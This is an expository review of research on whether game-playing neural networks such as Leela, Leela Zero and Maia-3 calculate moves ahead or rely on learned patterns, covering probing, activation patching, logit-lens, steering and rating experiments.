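In September 2024, p.b. tested the objection on Leela's value head, which estimates the chance of winning. The estimate should be high if the network picks the first move of a mating combination because it has found the mate, but may stay low if it picks the move by recognising a pattern.

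The test positions were chess compositions, which people design to be hard to guess and look unlike ordinary games. p.b. collected 193,704 from the website of Schwalbe, the German problem-chess association, then removed those with invented rules and checked the solutions with Stockfish. That left 54,424 in which White moves and wins. In many, White is so far ahead that almost any move wins and the hard part is winning quickly, which nobody trained Leela to do. So p.b. kept only the 1,895 with a single winning move, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

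Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the mate problems. Yet its average estimate of White's winning chances was only about 40% in the problems it solved, whatever the length of the mate, and about 30% in those it failed to solve. Material predicted the estimate far better. When White was too far behind in material, the average estimate fell to zero, even in problems where Leela had picked the winning move.

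A player who had calculated the mate would ignore the material, so this is good evidence that Leela usually had not calculated it, or at least that the result did not reach the value head. Jenner's explanation was that these problems are too hard, so Leela often can't understand them and gets many first moves right because they are natural moves to try. His filter, based on a weaker network, was meant to avoid such cases. p.b. had also considered such a filter, but expected critics to say that it selects problems on which networks of this type do badly.

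The compositions differ from the 2024 study's puzzles on this point. In those puzzles, interfering with the 3rd move's square lowered both the correct move's probability and the estimated chance of a win, so the two outputs depended on some of the same information. Running p.b.'s comparison on the filtered puzzles would show whether a correct move there comes with high confidence.

p.b. also found that Leela solved the longer mates more often than the shorter ones, the reverse of what one would expect from calculation. This result says less than the low confidence does. Composers of short problems have fewer moves in which to surprise the solver, so they tend to put the surprise in the first one, as p.b. noted. On Lichess puzzles the trend runs the other way, and BT4 solves fewer of the longer mates. The direction seems to depend on where the problems come from.

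p.b. concluded that the results fit a mixture in which patterns do most of the work and look-ahead occasionally helps, and that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's skill. Jenner objected to ruling this out on such an unusual set of problems, but he found it plausible that look-ahead supplies only a small part of the network's strength.

### Boards outside the training data

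Compositions are unusual, but nobody knows exactly how unusual they are for Leela. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, controlled the training data instead. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's preferred move, using about 528 million positions collected by Ruoss and colleagues. Before training, they removed the roughly 2.5 million positions in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network, without restricting it to legal moves, on boards of those kinds and on others that could not have appeared in its training data.

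| Test positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Many white knights and rooks against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

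The two rows of puzzles make the fairest comparison, because each puzzle has essentially one good move. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, a gap of 2.8 points could be chance, so a third queen on the board does not measurably weaken the network's tactics. This rules out memory for whole positions, but not p.b.'s patterns, which involve only a few squares and would still apply with an extra queen elsewhere.

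In the other rows, many moves may be about equally good, in which case a sound move will often differ from Stockfish's. This makes the last row hard to interpret. The network's move was among Stockfish's ten best in 13.8% of those positions, but a board with a dozen knights and rooks can easily have 80 legal moves, and a random choice among 80 would be in the top ten 12.5% of the time. The network seems to have done little better than chance there, although a short search would find a quick mate in many such positions.

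All the illegal moves on the unusual puzzles were moves of a pinned piece, which has to stay where it is because it shields its own king. In one puzzle, the network moved Black's queen to g2, which would have been checkmate if it had not exposed the black king to White's queen. A player who considered White's reply would have rejected the move. But the network illegally moved a pinned piece in only 4 of the 342 positions that had one, so it nearly always takes account of pins, whether by a learned rule or by checking the reply.

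The loss was larger in whole games. Mészáros and colleagues ran tournaments against Stockfish at its five lowest levels, where the engine still searches but makes deliberate errors. In standard chess, the network finished between levels 2 and 3. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank, it finished between levels 0 and 1, even though full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides. Search works the same way from any starting position, but the network played much worse from unfamiliar ones.

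A network that looked ahead would also lose strength in unfamiliar positions if it relied on learned judgement to choose candidate moves and assess the final positions. The tournaments therefore show how much the network depends on familiar positions, but not that it never calculates. On Lichess, its rating was about the same in Chess960 (1571) as in standard chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that its human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and lose strength in Chess960 too, but the researchers could not control who played against the network.

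In Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, Black wins by capturing everything White has. The network finished last and won only 76 of its 500 games, 45 as Black and 31 as White. Its habit of capturing pieces, learned from ordinary chess, also suits Black's aim in Horde. Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the network has more compositional structure than statistical pattern matching alone would give it. The evidence for this is strong for the rules of movement but much weaker for planning, and they themselves say that the network struggles where it needs long-term planning or new strategies.

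### Ladders in Go

The ladder in Go is a cleaner example of a long forced line. Players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and they capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In a ladder, the attacker leaves the defender's group with one empty neighbour, the defender extends the group so that it has two, and the attacker fills one of them. This repeats in a diagonal zigzag across the board until the group reaches the edge and is captured. If another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, lies in the path, the group connects to it and escapes.

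Go beginners learn early to read ladders, simple forced sequences whose outcome may lie 30 or more moves ahead (Facebook AI, 2019). An early version of Facebook's program ELF OpenGo won all 20 games against four leading professionals, yet *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that the network learned ladder moves slowly and never fully mastered them. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), many Go networks share this weakness, and the program KataGo overcame it only with a separate, hand-written module that reads ladders and passes the result to the network. Training on search results had not given these networks a reliable way to follow a ladder to its end.

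*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) examined how Leela Zero, a Go network without such a module, handles the problem. Its policy, like those of Leela's chess networks, learned to predict the outcome of a tree search. It is a convolutional network with 40 layers and 256 channels, each holding one number per point on the board. Du built 50 pairs of boards containing the start of a ladder, with a breaker on one board in each pair. The network gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one, so it can judge at least simple ladders.

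To find where the network forms this judgement, Du patched in activations from the board with the breaker. Patching channel 118 alone in the first five layers accounted for 79.9% of the difference in log probability, which would lower the move's probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel accounted for 15.7% of the difference.

The timing suggests the network does not play the ladder out. Information in Leela Zero travels at most two points per layer in each direction, and channel 118 responds to the breaker about as early as that limit allows. A ladder needs four moves, two by each side, to advance one point diagonally, so a breaker seven points away lies 28 moves ahead. Four or five layers leave little room to work through 28 moves in sequence, but enough for a shortcut, such as checking whether one of the defender's stones stands on the diagonal.

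Other details point to a shortcut. When Du moved one stone so that the board no longer contained a ladder, the network's chosen moves changed completely but channel 118 hardly changed. The channel seems to detect a stone in a certain place, while other parts of the network determine whether that matters. Ladders in the other three directions have similar but separate channels. The network is also less accurate on ladders when the part already on the board is unusually short or long, which Du attributes to the rarity of long ladders in real games. A longer start leaves fewer moves to play out, so those ladders should be easier to calculate, if anything.

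Patching Leela Zero had a large, specific effect because it changed information about a point that matters only many moves later, and the network had probably reached that information without following the moves. The effect of patching h4 in the chess experiments could have the same explanation. The comparison is limited because Leela Zero is a convolutional network and ladders are far more repetitive than chess combinations, which makes a shortcut easier to learn. But Du chose Go partly because it seems to reward general algorithms more than chess does, since a shape means much the same thing anywhere on the board, and the network still learned each ladder direction separately.

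Shortcuts of this kind can fail badly on rare shapes. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes an attack that leads several superhuman programs, including Leela Zero, to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring. One commenter on Du's post suspects that the networks pass a partial count of a group's safe internal spaces from stone to stone, and count the same space repeatedly when the group forms a ring. To test whether convolutional networks were to blame, the researchers who developed the attack trained a Go program that uses a transformer, but it was still vulnerable.

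### Experiments that would separate the accounts

The most direct test is to withhold some examples from training. In p.b.'s version, a network learns to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced mate. The experimenter removes one tactic from the mate examples but keeps it in the move examples, so the network will still play it. If the network can look ahead, it can follow its own predicted moves to the final position and report the mate. If it relies on patterns, its training has never linked this tactic to mate, and p.b. expects it to miss nearly all such mates.

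Jenner expects the network to report the mate if the withheld tactic is narrow. He is less sure about a broad class such as all back-rank mates, in which a king is trapped on its first row. He adds that success is more likely when the two predictions share most of the network. This is a weakness in the design, because the shared part might contain a general sign of a winning attack, which the mate prediction could use without any calculation. Failure would therefore be more informative than success, unless the withheld class is very broad.

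p.b. also suggested retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to mate one king. A general look-ahead procedure should carry over to them, while much of the stored knowledge about good play would be useless. Jenner would expect Leela to learn them faster than a new network does, but mostly for reasons closer to pattern recognition, so the two accounts do not clearly predict different results.

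An experimenter could avoid some of these problems by withholding one kind of defence from the training data. They could remove every position in which a bishop blocks a rook's mate on the h-file, but keep other rook mates and other blocks by bishops. They would then test the network on two versions of the knight puzzle, one with a black bishop on d2, where it can reach h6, and one with the bishop on a square from which it can't interfere. A network that calculates should reject the sacrifice only in the first version. Repeating the training without any blocks of rook mates, and then without blocks of any mate, would show how far the network generalises, which is what Jenner's range from patterns to algorithms describes.

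Filtering and retraining on this scale is practical, since Mészáros and colleagues did it with four H100 graphics processors. However, finding every instance of a tactic takes more work than counting queens, and a network trained on Stockfish's moves may differ from one trained on Leela's searches. If a network trained without examples of the defence still handled it, researchers could patch the activations on h6 and h4 in those positions. A large effect would be hard to attribute to a stored pattern, because the network would have had no examples to learn it from.

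## When the network finds the winning move and plays another

If T82 chooses its moves by looking ahead, it should play a winning line whenever it finds one. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reported many apparent exceptions, puzzles in which the winning move is the top choice partway through the network but the output is a different move. A later, expanded version, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, argues that look-ahead works normally in these puzzles and that a learned preference for safe play overrides its result.

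### Reading a move from every layer

Both versions rely on the logit lens, a method that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. The experimenter feeds the activations from an intermediate layer directly to the output head, skipping the later layers. This produces a full set of move probabilities for that layer.

In most language models this is easy, because each layer simply adds its update to the residual stream. T82 also normalises the stream after every update, so activations from an early layer are not in the form that the policy head expects. Each layer ℓ computes

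u_ℓ = LayerNorm(a · h_(ℓ−1) + Attention_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)))

h_ℓ = LayerNorm(a · u_ℓ + FeedForward_ℓ(u_ℓ))

where h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ and a is a constant of about 2.34. To read layer k, Sandmann and colleagues set the attention and feed-forward outputs of all later layers to zero but keep the normalisation steps with their learned scales. They also remove the constants that these steps would add. Keeping the constants changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer, so little depends on that choice.

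Some later versions of the lens train a small translator for each layer to reproduce the final output. Such a translator would tend to hide the disagreements between layers that this study is about, which is a good reason to use the untrained version. But the untrained lens shows a move that the network never plays in normal use. That move is ahead at that point, and the later layers may still process it further.

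T82's ranking of moves can change considerably between layers even when it gets the answer right, as the knight puzzle shows. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14. After layer 4, a rook move that attacks the black queen has a probability of 69.4%. The correct move, knight to g6, takes the lead only after layer 9, with 14.7%. It climbs to 53.1% after layer 12, drops to 33.2% after layer 13 and finishes at 70.7%.

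### Strength by layer

Sandmann and colleagues treated each layer's probabilities as a separate player and held a tournament in which every pair played 200 openings from both sides. They also ran the players as bots on Lichess, where they could face only other bots.

| Move read after | Tournament Elo | Lichess rapid rating |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 | 492 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 617 |
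| Layer 5 | 993 | 871 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 | 1,008 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 | 1,072 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 | 1,324 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 | 1,637 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2,268 | 2,237 |

Strength rises quickly to about 1,000 Elo, hardly changes through the middle layers and then more than doubles. The last layer alone adds about 600 points. In 10,000 positions from computer games, the ranking of the moves correlated little with the final ranking until about layer 12. The move probabilities were about as spread out in early layers as in late ones. The layers therefore reorder the moves, with much of the reordering near the end, rather than sharpening a vague early version of the final choice.

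### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct first move ranks first after some intermediate layer but not at the output. They collected such puzzles with filters like those of the original look-ahead study. The weak comparison network had to assign the first move a probability below 5% and the opponent's reply one above 70%. T82 also had to assign more than 50% to each of the player's later moves after the earlier moves had been played, so it can finish the combination if the first move is made for it.

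This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that T82 solves under the same filters. Forgotten puzzles are less common in a general set of 10,000 ordinary Lichess puzzles. T82 solves 88.6% of that set, and the published figures imply that about 450 are forgotten. Four other Leela networks also have layers that solve puzzles the final output gets wrong.

The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, meaning the player's material falls below its starting value at some point in the line. The correct first move is a check in 76.9% and a capture in 77.9%, but T82 plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Nearly half of the winning lines (45.6%) end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

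The published probabilities show that solutions can be forgotten in quite different ways. The table gives the probability of the winning move in the knight puzzle and in three forgotten puzzles.

| Winning first move | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to g6 (solved) | 0.5% | 0.1% | 14.7% | 53.1% | 33.2% | 70.7% |
| Queen takes on f1, mate in two | 45.7% | 47.5% | 56.1% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
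| Rook takes on g4, wins material | 0.7% | 71.7% | 83.1% | 86.9% | 61.0% | 12.1% |
| Pawn to g5, wins the queen | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 41.9% | 11.2% |

The queen capture on f1 leads after every layer from 0 to 13. Every other move loses, yet the network's output gives 37.0% to a queen retreat. The pawn move reaches 22.9% after layer 7 but soon falls below 1%. It leads only after layer 13 and loses its lead one layer later.

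The network often drops the solution at the very end. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the solution ranks first after the attention part of layer 14, so only the last feed-forward part can displace it. After layer 13, the solution ranks first in only 43.7%. The last attention step apparently brings many solutions back to first place just before the network drops them.

### Repeating the look-ahead tests

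Look-ahead may fail in these positions, with the intermediate layers picking the right move by luck. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests that Jenner and colleagues had used on solved puzzles.

For patching, the original study chose altered boards that pushed the correct move's probability below 10%. In forgotten puzzles that probability is often below 10% already, so the test on these puzzles instead required the move's log odds to fall by at least 1. As on solved puzzles, patching the 3rd move's target square had an unusually large effect that faded after layer 11.

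They counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if patching the 3rd move's square did more harm than 95% of the same patches on random squares. Of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could test, 85.9% met this standard. About 5% would pass by chance, so the result is clear, although it is evidence about a square rather than a represented move.

Setting the L12H12 weight between the two target squares to zero lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In 61.6% of them, it lowered the log odds more than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. For the queen capture on f1, removing this one weight cut the move's remaining output probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Of the other heads that *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* links to look-ahead, L12H17 and L13H3 behaved similarly, while L11H10 and L11H13 had no visible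 effect.

On the forgotten puzzles, probes predicted the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The experimenters had to give the probe the correct 1st move because T82 does not choose it. Part of the gap may be due to harder positions, since probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles.

So the parts that carry information about future moves are active when T82 fails, and they support the right move. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the algorithm has computed the solution. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because these are the same tests as before and they still don't show whether the network follows the line or recognises a pattern.

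### Steering against safe play

To find out what displaces the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues measured what kind of position each layer's moves lead to. They used the evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the engine whose evaluation consists of hand-written rules for things like king safety and threats. For a term c, a layer's concept preference is

Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · [c(position after m) − c(current position)]

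where π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to move m. Suppose a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) and 30% to one that worsens it by 10. Its preference for king safety is then 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11 centipawns.

Across 10,000 positions from computer games, early and middle layers gave more weight to moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Late layers gave more weight to moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This shift is consistent with late layers overriding the winning move, but play might also become more careful across layers simply because it becomes stronger. An intervention was needed to connect the shift with the failures.

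For each term and layer, they computed the direction in activation space that most increases the full network's preference for that term, averaged over all squares of the 10,000 positions. They then added or subtracted this direction on every square, at strengths from 0.25 to 1.5 times the average length of the activations. In the best setting, they subtracted the direction for reducing the opponent's threats from the activations after layer 13, at half the average length.

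They split the general set of 10,000 puzzles randomly in half, chose the steering strength on one half and tested it on the other, repeating this 200 times. The solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Fifty random directions, tested the same way, had a much smaller effect. With the strength fixed, the steered network solved 519 puzzles it had missed without steering and failed 129 it had solved. It also solved 71.7% of the 8,595 forgotten puzzles, none of which had been used to choose the setting.

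The rise of about four points on the general set is a better measure of steering than the 71.7%, because it also counts the correct moves that steering changes to wrong ones. The 71.7% comes from a set that contains only failures, so it can't include any such losses. Reading the move after layer 13 and skipping the last layer recovers 43.7% of that set without any steering.

Puzzles also reward aggression, so steering might work only because it makes captures and checks more likely, whatever their risk. Sandmann and colleagues measured how closely each Stockfish term tracks captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves, and steering tends to work better with terms that track them more closely. But three of the four safety-related terms work better than this relationship predicts. The exception is the player's own king safety, which works only in the last layers. The preference that steering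 removes therefore seems to involve danger as well as types of move.

Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, about 240 of the 519 gains. In those puzzles, the lens found no earlier solution to restore. This shows that T82 fails some puzzles because of its caution, but nearly half of the gains came from making it bolder where it had not already ranked the right move first.

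Steering works even early in the network. A push after layer 2 toward exposing the opponent's king raised the solve rate to 92.1%, with 186 losses. In the 240 forgotten puzzles it recovered, the correct move's probability followed nearly its usual course through the middle layers, and about three-quarters of the gain in log odds came in the final layer. This supports the claim that steering weakens the final drop rather than producing a better solution earlier.

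### What the search would have asked for

T82 was trained to match the results of a search, not to solve puzzles. If the search itself tends to reject these sacrifices, T82 would be matching its training target by rejecting them. Sandmann and colleagues therefore ran the self-play search on every puzzle, with the settings used to generate T82's training data, to see what target it would have produced.

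| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of visits on the correct move | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Correct move receives the most visits | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Loss against this target, full network | 2.22 | 0.52 |
| Loss against this target, move read after layer 13 | 1.72 | 1.03 |

The search would have favoured the sacrifice almost every time. In self-play it tries every legal first move at least once, even those the policy gives very little probability. After the sacrifice, the value head usually rates the position as winning, so the search visits that move more. However, T82 learned from searches guided by an earlier network, which may have needed more visits to find some of these moves.

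Training lowers the average loss, so it could still produce a last layer that overrides the correct move on thousands of puzzles, as long as that layer helps overall. The last layer makes predictions worse on forgotten puzzles but much better on solved ones. Across both sets, the average loss falls from about 1.21 after layer 13 to about 0.98 for the full network. The last layer also raises about 5,500 correct moves to first place, while displacing about 3,800 that ranked first after layer 13. Sandmann and colleagues think the positions in the forgotten puzzles probably never occurred in training, in which case training would not have corrected these failures directly.

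With its search switched on, the engine plays the right move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles after searching 8 positions and in 99.1% after 2,048. If it takes its move probabilities from layer 13 instead, it reaches 75.3% with 8 positions, but it then needs a little search to solve puzzles that the full network solves without any.

### Overruled or outvoted

Sandmann and colleagues describe a working algorithm whose answer the network overrides. The same results would fit a network that adds up many considerations, such as a capture, a check, lost material, an exposed king and a promising future move. Look-ahead would then be one of several influences on the output and would never have controlled it, even in the puzzles that T82 solves. BT4's missed mate in one looks like a case of this kind, because features unrelated to the mate lowered the probability of the mating move.

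The early layers give some support to this second reading. The queen capture on f1 is already the top move after layer 0, when the squares have exchanged information only once. At that stage T82 tends to give high probability to captures in general, and most forgotten solutions begin with a capture. A player of about 600 Elo that favors captures will sometimes choose a winning queen sacrifice simply because it is a capture. The pawn move to g5 is harder to explain this way, because it captures nothing and becomes the top move only after layer 13. The forgotten set probably includes both kinds of puzzle.

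Sandmann and colleagues also tested how much the intermediate solutions depend on look-ahead. They took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first after layer 13. They then removed the L12H12 weight and read layer 13 again. The correct move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of the puzzles, against 5.8% when they removed the head's strongest other weight. Removing the matching weight in L13H3 as well raised the figure to 44.4%, against 7.5% for the equivalent control. Both effects are lower bounds, because the information can take other routes. Look-ahead therefore sometimes determines which move ranks first, but in more than half of the puzzles the correct move still ranked first with both weights removed.

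The value head provides the best evidence that T82 has not finished calculating the winning line in forgotten puzzles. If it had, its estimated chance of winning should be high, but the average is only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. Once the winning move is played on the board, the average for forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%. In 97.0% of them, the value head rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after T82's choice. But this comparison requires playing both moves first, which is a step of search outside the network.

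Sandmann and colleagues attribute the low estimate to the network's own play. Averaging the estimates after each legal move, weighted by the policy's probabilities, gives a 23.0% chance of a win, close to the direct reading. A low estimate would make sense if the policy alone chose the moves, because it would probably miss the win. But the value head learned from games in which a search chose the moves, and the search finds nearly all of these solutions. An accurate forecast of such games would be much higher, so the value head seems to miss the win too. The last layer could be suppressing this estimate along with the move, since both heads read its output. Applying the lens to the value head would show whether the estimate was higher a layer or two earlier.

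Together, the results better fit a network that combines several influences on each move's score than one that first determines whether a line wins. Information about future moves raises the score of the right move, sometimes enough to rank it first, but a learned preference for safety can outweigh it. There is no evidence yet that T82 had computed that the line wins before it chose another move.

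Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge they have not found how the network implements its preference for safe play. Their interventions cover only T82. The Stockfish terms are stand-ins that judge a position one move ahead, so the network may use features that match none of them. They also can't say whether the override comes from chess, from the way this kind of transformer normalises its activations, or from something more general, because there is no Leela network with the other normalisation arrangement to compare.

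## What networks learn from imitating human players and engine verdicts

All the signs of look-ahead inside a chess network so far come from Leela, which learned from search results. Networks that learn to predict people's moves or an engine's verdicts can also play well, but researchers have studied their internals much less.

### Maia-3

The Maia project builds networks that play like people of a given strength. According to *UniMaia* (2026), the original 2020 Maia was a set of convolutional networks, one for each rating band, and Maia-2 (2024) replaced them with one network that takes the rating as an input. Monroe and colleagues built Maia-3 as a transformer in three sizes, with 5, 23 and 79 million parameters. Like T82, it scores a move from its source and target squares, and it has a module similar to smolgen.

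Maia-3 describes each square with 352 numbers, 256 of which encode the two players' ratings (128 for each player), so the whole network can use the ratings from the first layer. During training, the developers sampled about equally from 22 rating bands to keep mid-rated players from dominating the data.

The main test measures how often a network's first choice is the move the person played. It uses 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, excluding the first ten moves of each game, which are easy to memorise. The strongest earlier competitor was Allie, a network that takes the list of moves as input.

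| Network | Parameters | Search program attached | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
| Allie | 355 million | No | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest | 5 million | No | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest | 79 million | No | 57.1% |

No model could predict human moves with close to 100% accuracy, because people of the same strength play different moves in the same position. Monroe and colleagues suspect that the maximum accuracy for weak and average players is not far above 50%. Maia-3 improves most on earlier searchless networks when predicting the moves of very strong players, by up to five percentage points. Earlier projects often added a search program to predict these players' moves, but Maia-3 predicts them more accurately without one.

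It could do this by looking ahead or by knowing more patterns. The effect of network size is weak evidence for patterns. A larger network helps several times more with strong play than with weak play, but all three sizes have eight layers, so the larger ones have more numbers per square without having more steps in which to follow a line. Extra width is useful for storing patterns, though it might also let a network follow more lines side by side.

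Monroe and colleagues also trained a cross-layer transcoder on an earlier version of Maia-3. Unlike the transcoders that Lin and colleagues used on BT4, it lets a feature found in one layer also help reconstruct the output of later layers. It covers only the fourth and fifth layers, which the researchers chose partly because those layers had seemed the most interpretable.

The transcoder has 8,192 features. The researchers took the first 20 in each layer, effectively a random sample because the order is arbitrary, and printed descriptions for 38 of them. They could not interpret six. The descriptions of the others include an enemy knight pinned by a bishop, an enemy king in danger of mate on its back rank, and a square from which a knight could give check. Some of these features concern a possible next move, but no description mentions a reply or a later move in a line. This is weak evidence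 against look-ahead because it comes from two layers and nobody has tested how the features affect the choice of move.

### Turning up the rating

In the September 2026 preprint *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, David Litman kept Maia-3's weights fixed, raised its rating input from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100, and measured where in the network the important attention heads were.

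The main experiments use the 23-million-parameter version, which has 8 layers of 16 heads. For each position and rating, Litman removed one head at a time and recorded how much the score of a chosen move changed. This score is the one before the softmax, so it does not depend on the scores of other moves. If m_ℓ is the sum of the absolute changes from the heads in layer ℓ, the causal centre of mass is

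C = Σ_ℓ ℓ · m_ℓ / Σ_ℓ m_ℓ

Suppose heads in layer 2 cause 60% of the total change and heads in layer 5 cause 40%. The centre is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2. If the shares swap, it moves to 3.8.

Litman started with forks that attack the king and queen at once, using 500 positions from human games for each kind of forking piece. He kept only the positions in which the fork was the network's first choice at every rating. For comparison, he also measured the most probable move that was not a fork and the most probable blunder, meaning a move that leaves a piece free to capture.

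| Forking piece | Shift for the fork, in layers | Shift for the best other move | Shift for the blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | +0.52 | +0.22 | +0.21 |
| Bishop | +0.55 | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| Knight | +0.88 | +0.29 | +0.32 |
| Rook | +0.52 | +0.26 | +0.22 |

For all four pieces, the centre for forks moved later at each of the 18 steps. The shifts were larger than those Litman found after shuffling the ratings within each position 1,000 times (p < 0.001). The logit lens, which doesn't involve removing heads, gave a similar result. At higher ratings, the fork's score took more layers to reach 75% of its final value.

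As the rating rises, the best other move's centre still moves later, even though the move's probability falls from about 14% to between 6% and 9%. The probability of the blunders also falls, by more than half for three of the four pieces. These results count against the objection that the measure only tracks the network's rising confidence in a good move.

Litman notes that the shift toward late heads matches research on people, whose planning depth grows with expertise. But later layers do not necessarily represent later moves, and two of his results count against reading the shift simply as deeper calculation. The first is that the shift also occurs for blunders. If late heads mattered more because the network was following a good line further, there would be no obvious reason for the same shift to occur with a move that simply loses a piece.

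The second result comes from Lichess puzzles. For each kind of puzzle, Litman measured how much further the solution shifts than the best alternative in the same position.

| Kind of puzzle | Extra shift, in layers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | +0.513 | 0.480 to 0.546 |
| Capture of an undefended piece | +0.235 | 0.182 to 0.286 |
| Mate in 1 | +0.154 | 0.112 to 0.196 |
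| Mate in 2 | +0.098 | 0.053 to 0.143 |
| Mate in 3 | +0.115 | 0.062 to 0.164 |
| Long solution without mate | +0.097 | 0.044 to 0.145 |
| Sacrifice | +0.012 | −0.037 to 0.063 |

The extra shift shows no sign of growing with the length of the mate, although it should grow if the network used later layers to look further ahead. The intervals for the three mate lengths overlap, so their true order is uncertain. Taking an undefended piece, which needs hardly any calculation, has a larger extra shift than any of the mates. Litman detected no extra shift for sacrifices, although they are the puzzles in which T82 depends most on future squares.

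The blunder result does not rule out look-ahead. The measure uses absolute changes, so a late head that lowers a blunder's score counts as much as one that raises a fork's. If Maia-3 analysed the opponent's reply more thoroughly at high ratings, and so detected that the piece would be lost, the centre for blunders would also move later. An average over 128 heads could also hide a few that perform look-ahead.

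Litman suggests a simpler explanation, that the network relies on a general check for vulnerable pieces at low ratings and adds more specialised checks at higher ones. One head in layer 2 contributes about the same amount to forks at every rating. Two later heads, L5H2 and L7H12, contribute four to eight times as much to knight forks at 2500 as at 700, and account for 30% of the total effect at 2500. L5H2 mostly links a valuable piece's square to squares from which a knight could fork it. The explanation also fits the timing, since 63% of the shift for knight forks happens between 700 and 1200, where players are still learning to notice forks. However, Litman's reading of these heads is tentative because he bases it on their attention in a single position.

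### A fork as the sum of its parts

A knight fork of king and queen is a short sequence of moves in which the knight gives check, the king has to respond, and the knight takes the queen. A check alone wins nothing, and a queen attacked without check can usually move away. A network that followed the sequence would therefore find a gain in the combination that neither the check nor the attack on the queen offers alone.

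Litman's *fork around and find out part 2* (2026) tests this on the smallest Maia-3. He edited each position to remove the attack on the queen, the check, or both, and compared the scores of the same knight move:

I = fork − check only − queen attack only + neither

If the network only adds a bonus for the check to a bonus for attacking the queen, I is zero. It stayed near zero through most of the network and rose to about 1.5 at the end, though Litman was not sure the increase was meaningful. This small network therefore seems to score the fork by adding up its parts for most of the pass, but the rise at the end may reflect a step that recognises the combination. The scores come from the logit lens, so they miss any information that is not yet in a form the policy head can use.

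According to the same post, Litman at first thought the head that grades knight moves was a fork detector because removing it took the knight fork out of first place in 62 of 100 positions, while removing any other head in its layer did so in at most 11. In the later tests in *fork around and find out part 3*, removing it hardly changed the scores of forks by pawns (+0.10 on average) but raised those of pointless knight moves by 0.78.

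### Learning Stockfish's verdicts

Ruoss and colleagues trained DeepMind's searchless transformer on 15.3 billion Stockfish evaluations of single moves, from about 530 million positions. They also compared this training target with two others, Stockfish's evaluation of the whole position and its preferred move, using a 9-million-parameter network and a million games. They call training on the preferred move behavioral cloning, though the moves are Stockfish's rather than a human player's.

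| Training target | How a program gets a move from the network | Puzzles solved | Relative Elo, same games | Relative Elo, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | Runs it on every legal move and takes the highest value | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of the position | Runs it on the position after every legal move and takes the worst for the opponent | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
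| Stockfish's preferred move | Runs it once and takes the most probable move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

Elo ratings can't be compared across columns because each column has its own zero. A game yields about 30 times as many labels for moves as for positions. When Ruoss and colleagues equalised the number of labels, networks trained to predict the value of moves and those trained to predict the value of positions performed about equally well, but networks trained to predict the best move remained about 250 Elo points behind. They suspect this is because a label naming one move omits how good the other moves were, and that training on a full distribution over moves would close most of the gap. Leela's visit shares are a distribution of this kind.

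Another possible reason is that a network trained on the third target must compare the candidate moves itself in one pass, while with the first two targets a program outside the network compares them. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

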